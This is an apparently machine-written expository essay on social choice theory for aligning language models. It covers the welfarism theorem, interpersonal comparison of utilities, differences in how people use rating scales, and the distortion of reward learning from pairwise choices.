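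Three responses form a free triple if their feature vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of the three is a weighted sum of the other two. To show this, pick any three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. A stakeholder assigns these utilities to $x$, $y$ and $z$ if

$$\theta_n \cdot \phi(x) = a, \quad \theta_n \cdot \phi(y) = b, \quad \theta_n \cdot \phi(z) = c.$$

These equations have a solution whenever the feature vectors are independent, and we can choose each stakeholder's weights separately. In the lock example, suppose that the refusal mentions the risks and recommends a locksmith, and that three features describe the responses:

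| Response | Detail | Warning | Recommends a locksmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: answer with a warning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: answer in full | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The user's original utilities of 1, 3 and 6 correspond to the weights (3, 0, 1), and the bystander's utilities of 4, 3 and 1 correspond to (0.5, 2.5, 1.5). Every other set of utilities, including the strange ones in the theorem's proof, also corresponds to some choice of weights.

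Mongin uses a very similar fact in his theorem for many profiles. His outcomes form a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members, and utilities are weighted sums plus a constant. Any three outcomes that don't lie on one line can therefore have any utilities. This lets Mongin prove strong neutrality when the set has at least two dimensions, and he notes that the same framework covers cases without uncertainty. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) had already proved a related result in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, but it required a stronger form of independence, in which people's utilities for a single outcome determine its social utility.

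If one response has exactly twice the features of another, so that $\phi(y) = 2\phi(x)$, every stakeholder's utility for $y$ is twice their utility for $x$. Fixing one utility fixes the other, so no free triple contains both responses. The pair is still non-trivial, because people with a positive utility for $x$ prefer $y$ and people with a negative utility for $x$ prefer $x$. Since no chain can reach this pair, the domain isn't saturating and the theorem of Bordes and colleagues doesn't apply as it stands.

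We can compare $x$ with $y$ through a third response, $z$. Suppose $x$ has the utility vector $u$, so $y$ has $2u$, and the features of $z$ are independent of those of $x$. Then some profile leaves the vectors of $x$ and $y$ unchanged and gives $z$ the vector $u$. By Pareto indifference, $x$ ties with $z$. If a fourth response completes a free triple with $z$ and $y$, the ordering for that triple ranks $u$ against $2u$, and $x$ must rank against $y$ the same way. The same argument works for a response whose features are all zero.

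The chains also follow from linear algebra. We can get from any three responses with linearly independent features to any other such three by swapping one response at a time, keeping the features linearly independent at every step. So if every list of weights is possible, a set of candidates only needs to contain three such responses. Pareto indifference and independence then lead to one ordering of utility vectors that covers every pair of candidates.

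The doubled response is less of a problem if each stakeholder can also add a personal constant to all their utilities, as in Mongin's framework. Then $x$, $y$ and $z$ form a free triple unless their feature vectors lie on one line. We can't tell from people's choices between responses whether such constants exist, because a constant cancels out of every comparison.

### Few candidates, or too much agreement

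If the four responses to a prompt in OpenAI's survey vary separately in detail, tone and caution, three of them will probably have independent feature vectors. But a language model might write four responses that differ only in strictness. Their feature vectors then lie on one line, so there is no free triple and no bridge, however many features the developer uses to describe them.

Responses can also be independent only because of a very small difference in their features. Suppose D has the same features as B except for a score of 0.01 on recommending a locksmith, perhaps because it mentions one in passing. A person would need a weight of 300 on that feature to value D 3 points more than B. The algebra allows this, but it is hard to believe that anyone would give the feature that much weight. The derivation therefore depends heavily on the assumption that every list of weights is possible,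 and bounded rating scales could never show weights of this size.

The opposite problem is a pair on which nobody could disagree, such as B and a garbled copy of B with random characters in every sentence. Everyone prefers the clean version, so the pair is trivial, although people may differ about how much worse the garbled one is. A refusal can act as the bridge if each stakeholder could prefer it to the clean answer but could also rank it below the garbled one. In a profile where the refusal and the garbled copy have the same utility vector, they tie, and the common ordering already ranks the refusal against the clean answer.

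No bridge exists for a response of pure noise that everyone ranks below everything else. A rule could put the noise first in every profile, rank all other responses by the sum of utilities, and still satisfy Pareto indifference and independence. Weak Pareto rules this out. Bordes and colleagues prove that if all stakeholders have the same saturating set of possible utility functions, adding weak Pareto extends the common ordering to the trivial pairs.

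Trivial pairs matter more when only one person's preference is fixed. Suppose that a neighbour would always rank the publication of her private letters below every other response, while the user could have any utilities. A developer could always rank publication last and rank the other responses by the sum of utilities. This rule satisfies independence. It also satisfies Pareto indifference, which never applies to publication because the neighbour is never indifferent about it, and weak Pareto, which never favours publication because it always makes her worse off. But the rule isn't welfarist. Writing the user's utility first, it ranks (6, 1) below (3, 2) when (6, 1) comes from publishing the letters, and above (3, 2) when both vectors come from other responses.

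On this restricted domain, then, a right to privacy is compatible with all the theorem's other conditions. Le Breton and Weymark describe a similar case for Arrow's theorem, in which one person dictates the ranking of three outcomes and another dictates every comparison with a fourth. But the argument requires the neighbour to object in every possible profile. If the rule must also cover a neighbour who would be glad to have her letters published, the developer needs a reason other than her objection for still ranking publication last.

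### Evidence from the impact-space study

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply linear utilities to whole models instead of single responses. When a model chooses between two responses to a prompt, let $\alpha$ be the difference between their feature vectors. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha \cdot \theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its *impact* is the average

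$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\left(\sigma(\alpha \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

over the choices that it will face in deployment. Stakeholder $n$'s welfare is then $\theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta)$, where zero means being exactly as well off as with a model that chooses at random.

The impact vector plays the same role for a whole policy as the feature vector does for a response. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts, together with their limits, form a convex polytope centred on the random model. Finding the policy with the highest total welfare becomes a linear optimisation problem.

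Their result also helps with the problem of small candidate sets. If the choices in deployment differ in at least three independent directions, three achievable impacts are linearly independent. By the derivation above, one ordering of utility vectors must cover all policies, as long as every list of weights is possible. A developer who ranks policies therefore has more than enough outcomes, even if each prompt has only two candidate responses. This again assumes that a person's utility for a policy can be built up from single prompts.

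Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from four datasets of choices between two options. The largest analysis used Community Alignment, a dataset of over 200,000 comparisons of language-model responses by more than 3,000 annotators in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who made at least 20 comparisons and described the responses with 15 interpretable features. The other three datasets concern who should get a donated kidney, where a charity should send surplus food, and whom a self-driving car should spare in trolley problems.

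To test linearity, the researchers added the square of each feature and compared how well the models with and without these squares predicted held-out choices. The table also shows whether people disagreed mainly about the direction of a feature's effect or only about its strength.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squares | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 89.1% | Strength |
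| Food donation | 7 | 79.5% | 77.6% | Strength |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 60.1% | 58.6% | Direction |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 74.5% | 77.3% | Direction |

The last column is the most useful evidence about the domain. If everyone agreed that more detail is better, two responses that differed only in detail would form a trivial pair. For language-model responses, many annotators' weights fall on each side of zero, which suggests that few pairs are trivial. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each annotator made only 57 comparisons on average and the model has 15 weights to estimate. The researchers also estimated how much each annotator's participation affects every other annotator's welfare. Separate estimates from two random halves of each person's comparisons correlated at only 0.39.

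The linearity test gives some support for treating utilities as linear, but it is limited. For language-model responses, adding the squares improved accuracy but worsened log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, and it helped only 1,079 of the 2,387 annotators. If people's utilities do include the squares, choosing a policy as if they were linear would lose about 4% of the achievable welfare in this dataset, and less in the other three. In the trolley problems, even the linear model had a log loss of 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving both options a probability of one half every time, so individual weights from that dataset are not very reliable.

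The welfarism theorem doesn't depend much on whether utilities are more flexible than a weighted sum. A utility function with squared terms is still linear in a longer list of features, and adding features can't make independent responses dependent. The bigger risk to the theorem is that real utilities are less varied than the linear model allows. For example, if everyone who wanted more caution also wanted shorter answers in the same proportion, the two features would behave like one. The study compares linear utilities only with more flexible ones, so it doesn't rule this out.

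### Who loses under each rule

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a model:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the stakeholders' welfare.
- Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback pools everyone's choices without recording who made them.
- A *random dictatorship* picks a stakeholder at random and follows that person's preferences. It is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.
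- The harm-bounded rule maximises the sum among policies that keep everyone's welfare above a floor.

With the language-model data, the first three rules all leave some annotators worse off than they would be under a model that chooses at random. The harm-bounded rule prevents losses below its floor, but it lowers average welfare, and a higher floor lowers it more. Most of this reduction comes from protecting a small number of annotators, which substantially lowers everyone else's welfare.

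The random dictatorship loses 26% of the highest achievable total welfare for language-model responses. It loses 15.7% in kidney allocation, 31% in food donation and 41.8% in the trolley problems, and the loss is larger where majorities are narrower. In theory it could lose almost all of the total if a few people cared intensely about something and most people weakly preferred the opposite, but none of the four datasets has that structure. When people's choices are nearly deterministic, the random dictatorship also spreads welfare most evenly.

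If the prompts in training match those in deployment, pooled training gives each person the same expected welfare as picking a random annotator for every choice and copying that person's answer. This is a random dictatorship if annotators always choose what they prefer and each contributes the same share of the labels on every prompt. If their choices are noisy, an annotator can gain by exaggerating their preferences.

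Only some of these rules fit a single ordering of utility vectors. The utilitarian rule does, and so does a harm bound with the same floor in every profile, because we can rank vectors that meet the floor above those that don't and use the sum within each group. But the study also tests a floor that lets each person lose at most 5% of the best welfare that any policy could give them. This floor depends on which other policies are available, so a ranking based on it violates independence, much as relative utilitarianism does.

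Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the chosen features. Their guarantees are exact only if a developer keeps the model's internal representation fixed and trains a linear layer on top of it. If training changes the representation, or the features omit something that people care about, the guarantees hold only for the approximation. They don't claim that 15 dimensions are enough, and they leave measuring the error to future work. They also assume that the developer knows roughly which prompts the model will face, and they don't address who should set the weights and the floors.

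### What would settle the question

Data alone cannot settle whether preferences are varied enough. A developer first has to decide whom the rule is for, including future groups and people affected in different roles.

After that, the most informative test would compare the 15-feature model with a much simpler one, in which each person has a favourite point on a single scale of strictness. If the simple model predicted new choices equally well, people's preferences might be close enough to single-peaked for majority rule to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If it did clearly worse, and especially if many people consistently ranked the answer with a warning last, this way of avoiding the conclusion would not be available. A developer could also take three responses to the same prompt and check whether all possible rankings occur, and whether the sizes of people's gains and losses vary independently.

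Pairs that look trivial need a different approach, because a survey can miss rare preferences. If none of 2,387 randomly chosen people preferred to have their private letters published, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.13% of the population did. Among 10 million users, that could still be about 12,500 people. Looking for such people directly, for instance by asking writers and public figures, would be more efficient, since one sincere example would show that the preference is possible.

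## Can one person's utility numbers be compared with another's?

Even if one ordering of utility vectors covers every population, it is of little use when the numbers mean different things for different people. In the lock example, the utilitarian preferred answering in full (C) to answering with a warning (B) because the user gains 3 and the bystander loses only 2. That argument assumed a shared scale. If the two people had rated the outcomes themselves in a survey, the user might be someone who exaggerates, and the user's gain of 3 could matter less than the bystander's loss of 2. Someone who ranks by the minimum utility needs to know instead whether a person with a 1 is really worse off than a person with a 3.

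### Changes that must not affect the ranking

Theorists specify what is comparable by listing the changes to the utility numbers that preserve every meaningful comparison. *Information invariance* requires the social ranking to stay the same under all these changes. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not the weather, so a sound conclusion about the weather can't depend on the scale.

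In the table, $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $\varphi$ is any increasing function, $a$ is any positive number and $b$ is any number. A subscript $i$ means the function or number can differ between people.

| What we can compare | Allowed change to $u_i$ | Sum allowed? | Minimum and leximin allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own ranking (ordinal, no comparison between people) | $\varphi_i(u_i)$ | No | No |
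| Each person's own gains and losses (cardinal, no comparison between people) | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | No | No |
| Different people's gains and losses | $a u_i + b_i$ | Yes | No |
| Different people's levels | $\varphi(u_i)$ | No | Yes |
| Different people's levels, gains and losses | $a u_i + b$ | Yes | Yes |

We can check these entries with the lock example, where the original sums are 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. If only levels are comparable, we can replace every 6 with 4.5, since this keeps all the numbers in the same order. C's sum falls to 8.5, so B has the highest sum, but the ranking by the minimum doesn't change. If only gains and losses are comparable, we can add 10 to all of the bystander's and operator's utilities. The ranking by sums doesn't change, but the user becomes the worst off under every option, so the ranking by the minimum puts C first instead of B. If nothing is comparable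 between people, we can triple the bystander's utilities. The sums become 16 for A, 15 for B and 12 for C, so A, the refusal, comes first.

These conditions narrow the choice of ordering considerably. Blackorby and Bossert report that if only levels are comparable, any ordering that satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity must rank outcomes by the utility of whoever holds some fixed position, such as the worst off or the second worst off. If levels and differences are both comparable and there are at least three people, utilitarianism and leximin are almost the only orderings that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, a very mild preference for equality, and a requirement that people who are equally well off in both outcomes not affect the ranking. The exceptions are variations on utilitarianism that differ only in how they rank utility vectors with equal sums.

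If zero means the same for everyone, as it might on the scale from −10 to 10 in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, more rankings are possible. For example, a rule can count negative utilities twice as heavily as positive ones. Full comparability of levels and differences isn't enough for such a rule, because adding the same constant to everyone's utilities preserves those comparisons but can change which utilities are negative.

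### Why Arrow's theorem returns

Using utilities instead of rankings avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem only if we can compare one person's utilities with another's. Sen proved in 1970 that without such comparisons the impossibility remains, even if we know the relative sizes of each person's own gains and losses.

Once there is a single ordering of utility vectors, the ranking of two outcomes depends on just two numbers for each person, and two numbers can't show how large a gain is. The user's utilities for B and C are 3 and 6. If we multiply all the user's utilities by 97/3 and subtract 94, they become 3 and 100. In general, suppose a person has the utilities $u_i$ and $v_i$ for two outcomes, and $\varphi_i$ is any increasing function. If $u_i \neq v_i$, setting

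$$a_i = \frac{\varphi_i(v_i) - \varphi_i(u_i)}{v_i - u_i}, \qquad b_i = \varphi_i(u_i) - a_i u_i$$

gives a change of the form $a_i u_i + b_i$ that has the same effect on both numbers as $\varphi_i$. (If $u_i = v_i$, adding a constant is enough.) A ranking that ignores all changes of this form must therefore ignore all increasing changes, so it uses only people's rankings. To give the user's gain from B to C a size, we would have to compare it with another of the user's gains, such as the one from A to B, but independence excludes A.

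With two people, we can show directly that this leads to a dictator. Suppose only the user and the bystander count, and write each vector with the user's utility first. If (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1), then any vector ranks above another in which the user is worse off and the bystander is better off, because separate increasing functions can turn 0 and 1 into any other two numbers in the same order without changing the ranking. The user therefore wins every disagreement, which makes the user a dictator. (Weak Pareto and transitivity cover the cases where the bystander is indifferent.) If (0, 1) ranks higher, the bystander is a dictator by the same argument.

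The remaining possibility is that (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie. We can change the user's 1 to 2 and the bystander's 0 to 0.5, which turns (1, 0) into (2, 0.5) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Then (2, 0.5) must also tie with (0, 1), and by transitivity with (1, 0). But both people are better off with (2, 0.5) than with (1, 0), so this violates weak Pareto.

Arrow and Sen concluded that social choice needs comparisons between people. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains that most current theorists reject this, because a rule can also avoid dictatorship by violating independence. Relative utilitarianism does this by rescaling each person's utilities by their best and worst outcomes, which cancels any $a_i$ and $b_i$. But Baccelli argues that relaxing independence also introduces comparisons between people, of welfare or of something else. That seems right for relative utilitarianism,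 which treats the step from worst to best as equally important for everyone. A developer who keeps independence, and so wants a single ordering of utility vectors, has to compare people's utilities more directly.

### A real change or a change of scale?

The invariance condition is reasonable when only the scale has changed. Morreau and Weymark object that, together with the conditions of the welfarism theorem, it also restricts how we can respond when people's lives really change. They credit Sen with noticing the problem. If everyone's utilities double, the unit of measurement may have halved or everyone may be better off, and the condition requires the same social ranking in both cases.

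In their example, a planner considers a certain level of well-being the minimum acceptable. If everyone reaches it in both outcomes, the planner ranks them by the sum of utilities, and otherwise by the minimum. Morreau and Weymark suggest reading the numbers as life expectancies, with 25 years as the acceptable level.

| Situation | $x$ | $y$ | Acceptable level | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
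| Original, in years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | $x$, by the sum |
| Everyone's life expectancy halves, in years | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | $y$, by the minimum |
| The same lives, in half-years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | $y$, by the minimum |

At first everyone reaches 25 years, and $x$ ranks higher by 110 to 100. When life expectancies halve, someone in $x$ has only 20 years, so $y$ ranks higher. Measuring the same lives in half-years should make no difference, so $y$ must still rank higher. But the utility vectors are now the same as in the first row, where $x$ ranked higher. No single ordering of utility vectors can give both rankings, even though the planner's policy is sensible.

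Morreau and Weymark's solution is to include the scales in the rule's input. A *scale* consists of the numbers a person may use and an interpretation of what they mean. Pareto indifference and independence then apply only while everyone's scale stays fixed. The domain must contain every profile of utility functions that the scales allow. Given this domain, the two conditions hold if and only if each list of scales $S$, with one scale for each person, has its own ordering $R^*_S$ of the utility vectors it allows, such that

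$$x \, R_{(U,S)} \, y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U(x) \, R^*_S \, U(y)$$

for all outcomes $x$ and $y$ and every profile $U$ that uses these scales. The proof repeats the original one for each list of scales.

Invariance now only determines how to convert an ordering for years into one for half-years, and doesn't restrict the ordering we choose for years. In the usual framework, it restricts the choice much more. If only utility differences can be compared between people, ranking by the sum of utilities is the only ordering that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto.

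Morreau and Weymark add that this avoids Arrow's theorem even when utilities are ordinal and not comparable, because the scale's interpretation adds information. This escape seems limited. If 40 means forty years of life for both people, their numbers are comparable. If it only marks a place in each person's own ranking, the planner still has no reason to favour one person's gain over another's.

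The objection makes no difference to a planner who always uses the same scales, since the theorem then reduces to the original. It matters more to a developer who compares surveys from different years. If an assistant improves but people still give its best response a 7 out of 7, the numbers don't reflect the improvement.

### Ratings from one to seven

The welfarism theorem still holds when utilities are on a bounded scale. If three people rate responses from 1 to 7, there are 343 possible utility vectors, and the theorem gives an ordering of them. The proof works as before because it only moves existing vectors from one outcome to another. But the usual arguments from invariance need care, because adding 1 to every rating would turn a 7 into an 8, which isn't on the scale.

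The numbers may also stand only for an order. Morreau and Weymark mention health surveys that ask people to choose between excellent, very good, good, fair and poor. Researchers often code these answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but if only the order has meaning, 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be just as valid. Suppose three people rate response A excellent, fair and fair, and response B very good, good and good. B has the higher total under the first code, by 10 to 9, but A has the higher total under the second, by 14 to 10.

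*Majority judgment*, a method developed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, avoids this problem by ranking outcomes by their median grade (the lower of the two middle grades when the number of grades is even). The second response in the example wins with either code, because its median is "good" and the other's is "fair". If the medians are equal, we remove one median grade from each outcome and compare the medians of the rest, and so on.

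In the lock example, A, B and C all have a median of 3. After we remove a 3 from each, the lower of the two remaining numbers is 1 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so B comes first. The last remaining numbers are 4 for A and 6 for C, so C comes second. Leximin gives the same ranking here, but it ranks (3, 3, 3) above (1, 5, 5), and majority judgment does the opposite.

Majority judgment is Morreau and Weymark's second example of a rule that satisfies their version of welfarism. It doesn't need comparable differences, but "good" has to mean the same thing to everyone. Balinski and Laraki claim that people who use the same grades tend to develop a common understanding of them over time. That is plausible for wine judges, who grade repeatedly, but less so for survey participants who each rate a few responses once.

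### How differently people use rating scales

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings that about 1,400 people gave to responses from 21 language models, using a slider from 1 to 100. In 40 cases, different people got the same response to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. Three people who said hello and got the same greeting scored it 24, 100 and 1. In the 44 cases where one person rated identical responses, the scores differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. Careless use of the slider therefore explains little of the disagreement, though these samples are small and many of the prompts were greetings.

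The 35-point gap could still reflect different preferences rather than different uses of the scale. Someone who gives every response a low score may be a harsh rater, or all the models may serve that person badly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* acknowledges that its data can't separate these explanations. Rescaling each person's scores to a common average and spread would correct for harsh rating, but it would also hide real dissatisfaction with all the models. In practice, the models came out in the same order with and without rescaling. This suggests that differences in scale use matter little in an average over many people and conversations, but they could still matter when a developer ranks responses to one prompt.

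To separate scale use from real differences, we need questions with the same right answer for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked 3,358 online workers in the United States 18 such *calibration questions* in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). Half were visual, such as rating the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100, and half described a situation in the respondent's life. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a linear function of the average person's answers, so two numbers describe how someone uses the scale. A *shifter* moves all their answers up or down, and a *stretcher* spreads them out or squeezes them together.

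The differences were large. A shifter one standard deviation above average raises every answer by 7.87 points. About 95% of stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so a difference that the average person would report as 10 points could be 4 points for one person and 16 for another. These habits are also fairly stable, since roughly half of the variation in shifters and nearly 90% in stretchers persisted over about seven weeks. Demographic variables explained only 7% and 14% of the variation, so most of it would remain after adjusting for country or age.

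Shifters and stretchers correspond to the $b_i$ and $a_i$ in the table of allowed changes. Different shifters don't affect a ranking by sums, because they add the same amount to a person's rating of every response, but different stretchers do, because they give some people more weight than others. Both can change a ranking by the minimum.

With many people, different stretchers may still do no harm. Let $d$ be a person's true preference for $x$ over $y$, measured on the average person's scale, and $\beta$ their stretcher, which averages 1. If the random errors average out, the mean reported difference is

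$$E(\beta d) = E(d) + \mathrm{Cov}(\beta, d).$$

The ratings therefore give the right average if stretchers are unrelated to preferences. But suppose 60% of people prefer $x$ by 10 points and 40% prefer $y$ by 12, so $x$ is better by 1.2 points on average. If the first group's stretcher is 0.8 and the second's is 1.3, $y$'s reported average is 1.44 points higher. This could happen if people from one culture tend both to avoid the ends of the scale and to want stricter assistants.

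### Methods of correction

The simplest correction is to compare ratings only within one person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the PRISM ratings by comparing the scores each participant gave to different responses to the same prompt, which cancels any tendency to rate everything high or low. The median gap between the highest and lowest score in a conversation was 52 points, so plenty of variation remained. But this method doesn't cancel differences in how widely people spread their scores. For participants' ratings of how important various qualities are in an AI model, the paper also divided by each person's spread. That makes sense for studying relative priorities, but in an input to a social ranking it would erase any real difference in how much people care.

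Calibration questions can avoid this, but they rely on the strong assumptions that everyone perceives the same thing and that people, on average, use the scale the same way for calibration questions as for the questions of interest. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use carry over from one kind of question to another. Described situations are closer to ordinary survey questions than circles are, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives.

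Correcting one person's ratings is also unreliable, because it requires dividing by an estimated stretcher, which is noisy and sometimes close to zero even with 18 questions. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct only statistics for whole groups, such as averages. A developer could correct the average rating of each response in the same way, but this doesn't provide the individual utilities needed to identify who is worst off.

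Psychologists have another tool, the *many-facet Rasch model*. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and AI ratings of summaries:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating } c+1)}{P(\text{rating } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on quality $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of getting from rating $c$ to the next one. The severity term acts like a shifter. It is a good correction if raters judge by a shared standard, but the model assumes that each summary has one true quality. In the lock example, the model would treat the conflict between the user and the bystander as error.

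AI raters also use scales differently from people. When outside raters scored PRISM responses for *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who read the responses gave about the same average score as the original participants. People who heard them scored them about 7 points higher, and AI raters scored text about 10 points higher and audio about 18. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models ranked comments on a hate speech scale in the same order as people did, but diverged from them at the severe end.

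The choice of scale can also matter. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and AI raters agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on a scale from 0 to 10. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) recommends checking AI scores on several scales, because changing the scale can change what a score means as well as its size.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) instead proposes training reward models on how much money annotators would pay to get one response rather than another. Dollars provide a common unit, but the proposal assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many they already have. Even if that were true of each person, a dollar could be worth far more to a poor annotator than to a rich one, so the method would give rich people's preferences extra weight.

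All these methods also need each person's scale to be roughly linear, so that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 6 to 7. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tested how much this matters by recalculating over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers on well-being. Mild departures from linearity rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative, but they made the relative sizes of effects unreliable. A utilitarian needs those relative sizes to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

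### What would settle whether ratings are comparable

A developer could include calibration questions in a survey about model behaviour and repeat them some weeks later. Some rating habits are specific to one type of question, so circles alone wouldn't be enough. The survey could also ask people to rate AI mistakes with the same consequences for everyone, such as one that makes a described user lose a day's work. If the visual questions and the described situations gave similar stretchers for each person, we could trust both more.

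The next step would be to test whether the corrected ratings predict anything besides other ratings. Participants could say how many minutes of dull work they would do to make their preferred response the default, and then do that work. If the ratings are comparable, people who report the same gap between two responses should accept similar amounts of work on average. Some people have less free time than others, so the developer should compare several kinds of sacrifice.

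Some rankings don't depend on whether people's numbers are comparable. If the lock numbers are ratings, C has a higher true sum than B unless the user's stretcher is more than 1.5 times the bystander's. For two people drawn at random from the distribution that Benjamin and colleagues estimated, the chance of a difference that large is about one in six. If the user gained 6 points and the bystander lost 1, the user's stretcher would have to be over six times the bystander's to reverse the ranking, and the chance of that would be well under 1%. A developer could use this method to check which of its rankings hold under plausible differences in scale use.

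Surveys can't settle the moral part of the question. Calibration can show that two people see the same shade of grey when one reports 30 and the other 60, but not that equally strong preferences deserve equal weight, or that someone who wants a response badly would benefit from it just as much. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that even thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about a similar question, how much extra income is worth to people with different incomes. A developer who ranks responses by people's ratings should therefore publish how it converts the ratings into utilities, because the conversion can change which response wins as easily as the choice between the sum and the minimum can.

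## What can choices between responses reveal about utilities?

Most of the feedback that developers train on consists of choices between two responses, rather than ratings that could be converted into utilities. These choices are pooled from many people, often without a record of who chose what. To apply a social welfare ordering, such as ranking by the sum, a developer needs vectors of utilities, which here measure strength of preference. The choices may not contain enough information to determine these vectors, even if everyone answers sincerely and the developer has unlimited data.

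### The same win rate with different average utilities

Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities. If someone's utility for answering in full (C) exceeds their utility for answering with a warning (B) by $d$, they pick C with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. People in two towns compare these responses.

| Town | Share of people | Utility for C minus utility for B | Chance of picking C |
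|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | −0.41 | 39.9% |
| Second | 80% | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Second | 20% | 5.5 | 99.6% |

In the second town, C wins 0.8 × 25.0% + 0.2 × 99.6% = 39.9% of the comparisons, the same as in the first. But C's utility minus B's averages −0.41 in the first town and 0.8 × (−1.1) + 0.2 × 5.5 = 0.22 in the second, so a utilitarian should choose B in the first town and C in the second. A reward model trained on the pooled choices gives B a lead of 0.41 in both.

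More annotators wouldn't help, because the two towns produce the same data however many people answer. This happens because the formula isn't linear. When someone's lead for C rises from 3 to 5.5, their chance of picking C rises only from 95.3% to 99.6%, so the stronger preference barely affects the choices. If the chance rose in a straight line, say by 5 percentage points for each unit of utility, the pooled win rate would depend only on the average lead, and C would win 48% of comparisons in the first town and 51% in the second. Halpern and colleagues point out that whenever the link between utility and choice isn't linear, choices can fail to reveal average utility, even with only two responses. If people always pick the response they prefer, the win rate measures only how many people prefer each response, not how strongly.

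### How much can a developer lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage. They define the *distortion* of a rule as the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any response could achieve}}{\text{average utility that the rule achieves}},$$

where the worst case is over all populations and the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds a best response, and a distortion of 3 means that it can end up with a third of the achievable average.

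Their results assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that a person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number $\beta$, which is the same for everyone, measures how consistently people choose. All the bounds use the quantity

$$K = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | $K$: lowest distortion possible with one comparison per person | $K^2$: upper bound for standard reward learning |
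|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $K$ when there are many responses. Suppose that $\beta = 5$ and that 19.9% of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority nearly always picks the special response and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so overall the special response wins half its comparisons. All the other pairs split evenly too. The data therefore don't show which response is special. A rule can do no better than chance at picking it, and with 100 responses will nearly always pick a different one. But the special response has an average utility of 0.199, about 2.5 times the others' 0.080. If we replace 0.1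 with ever smaller numbers, and shrink the minority to keep the win rates even, the ratio approaches 2.53.

Nash learning, which looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent, attains this lower bound. The proof is short. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \left(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\right)v.$$

Let $u$ be a person's utility for a response from the Nash policy and $v$ their utility for a response from the best policy. At equilibrium, people prefer the Nash policy's response at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. Averaging the right side gives

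$$0 \le \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\text{Avg}(\text{Nash}) - \left(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\right)\text{Avg}(\text{best}).$$

The best average is therefore at most $\frac{\beta}{4} / (\sigma(\beta)-\frac12)$ times the Nash average, and this number equals $K$.

Standard reward learning ranks responses by Borda score, so its comparison of two responses depends partly on how each does against other responses. The proof of its upper bound has to use the inequality twice, which gives a bound of $K^2$. Gölz and colleagues also show that its distortion is always greater than $K$ when there are at least three responses, and is at least about $\beta$, twice that of Nash learning, when $\beta$ is large.

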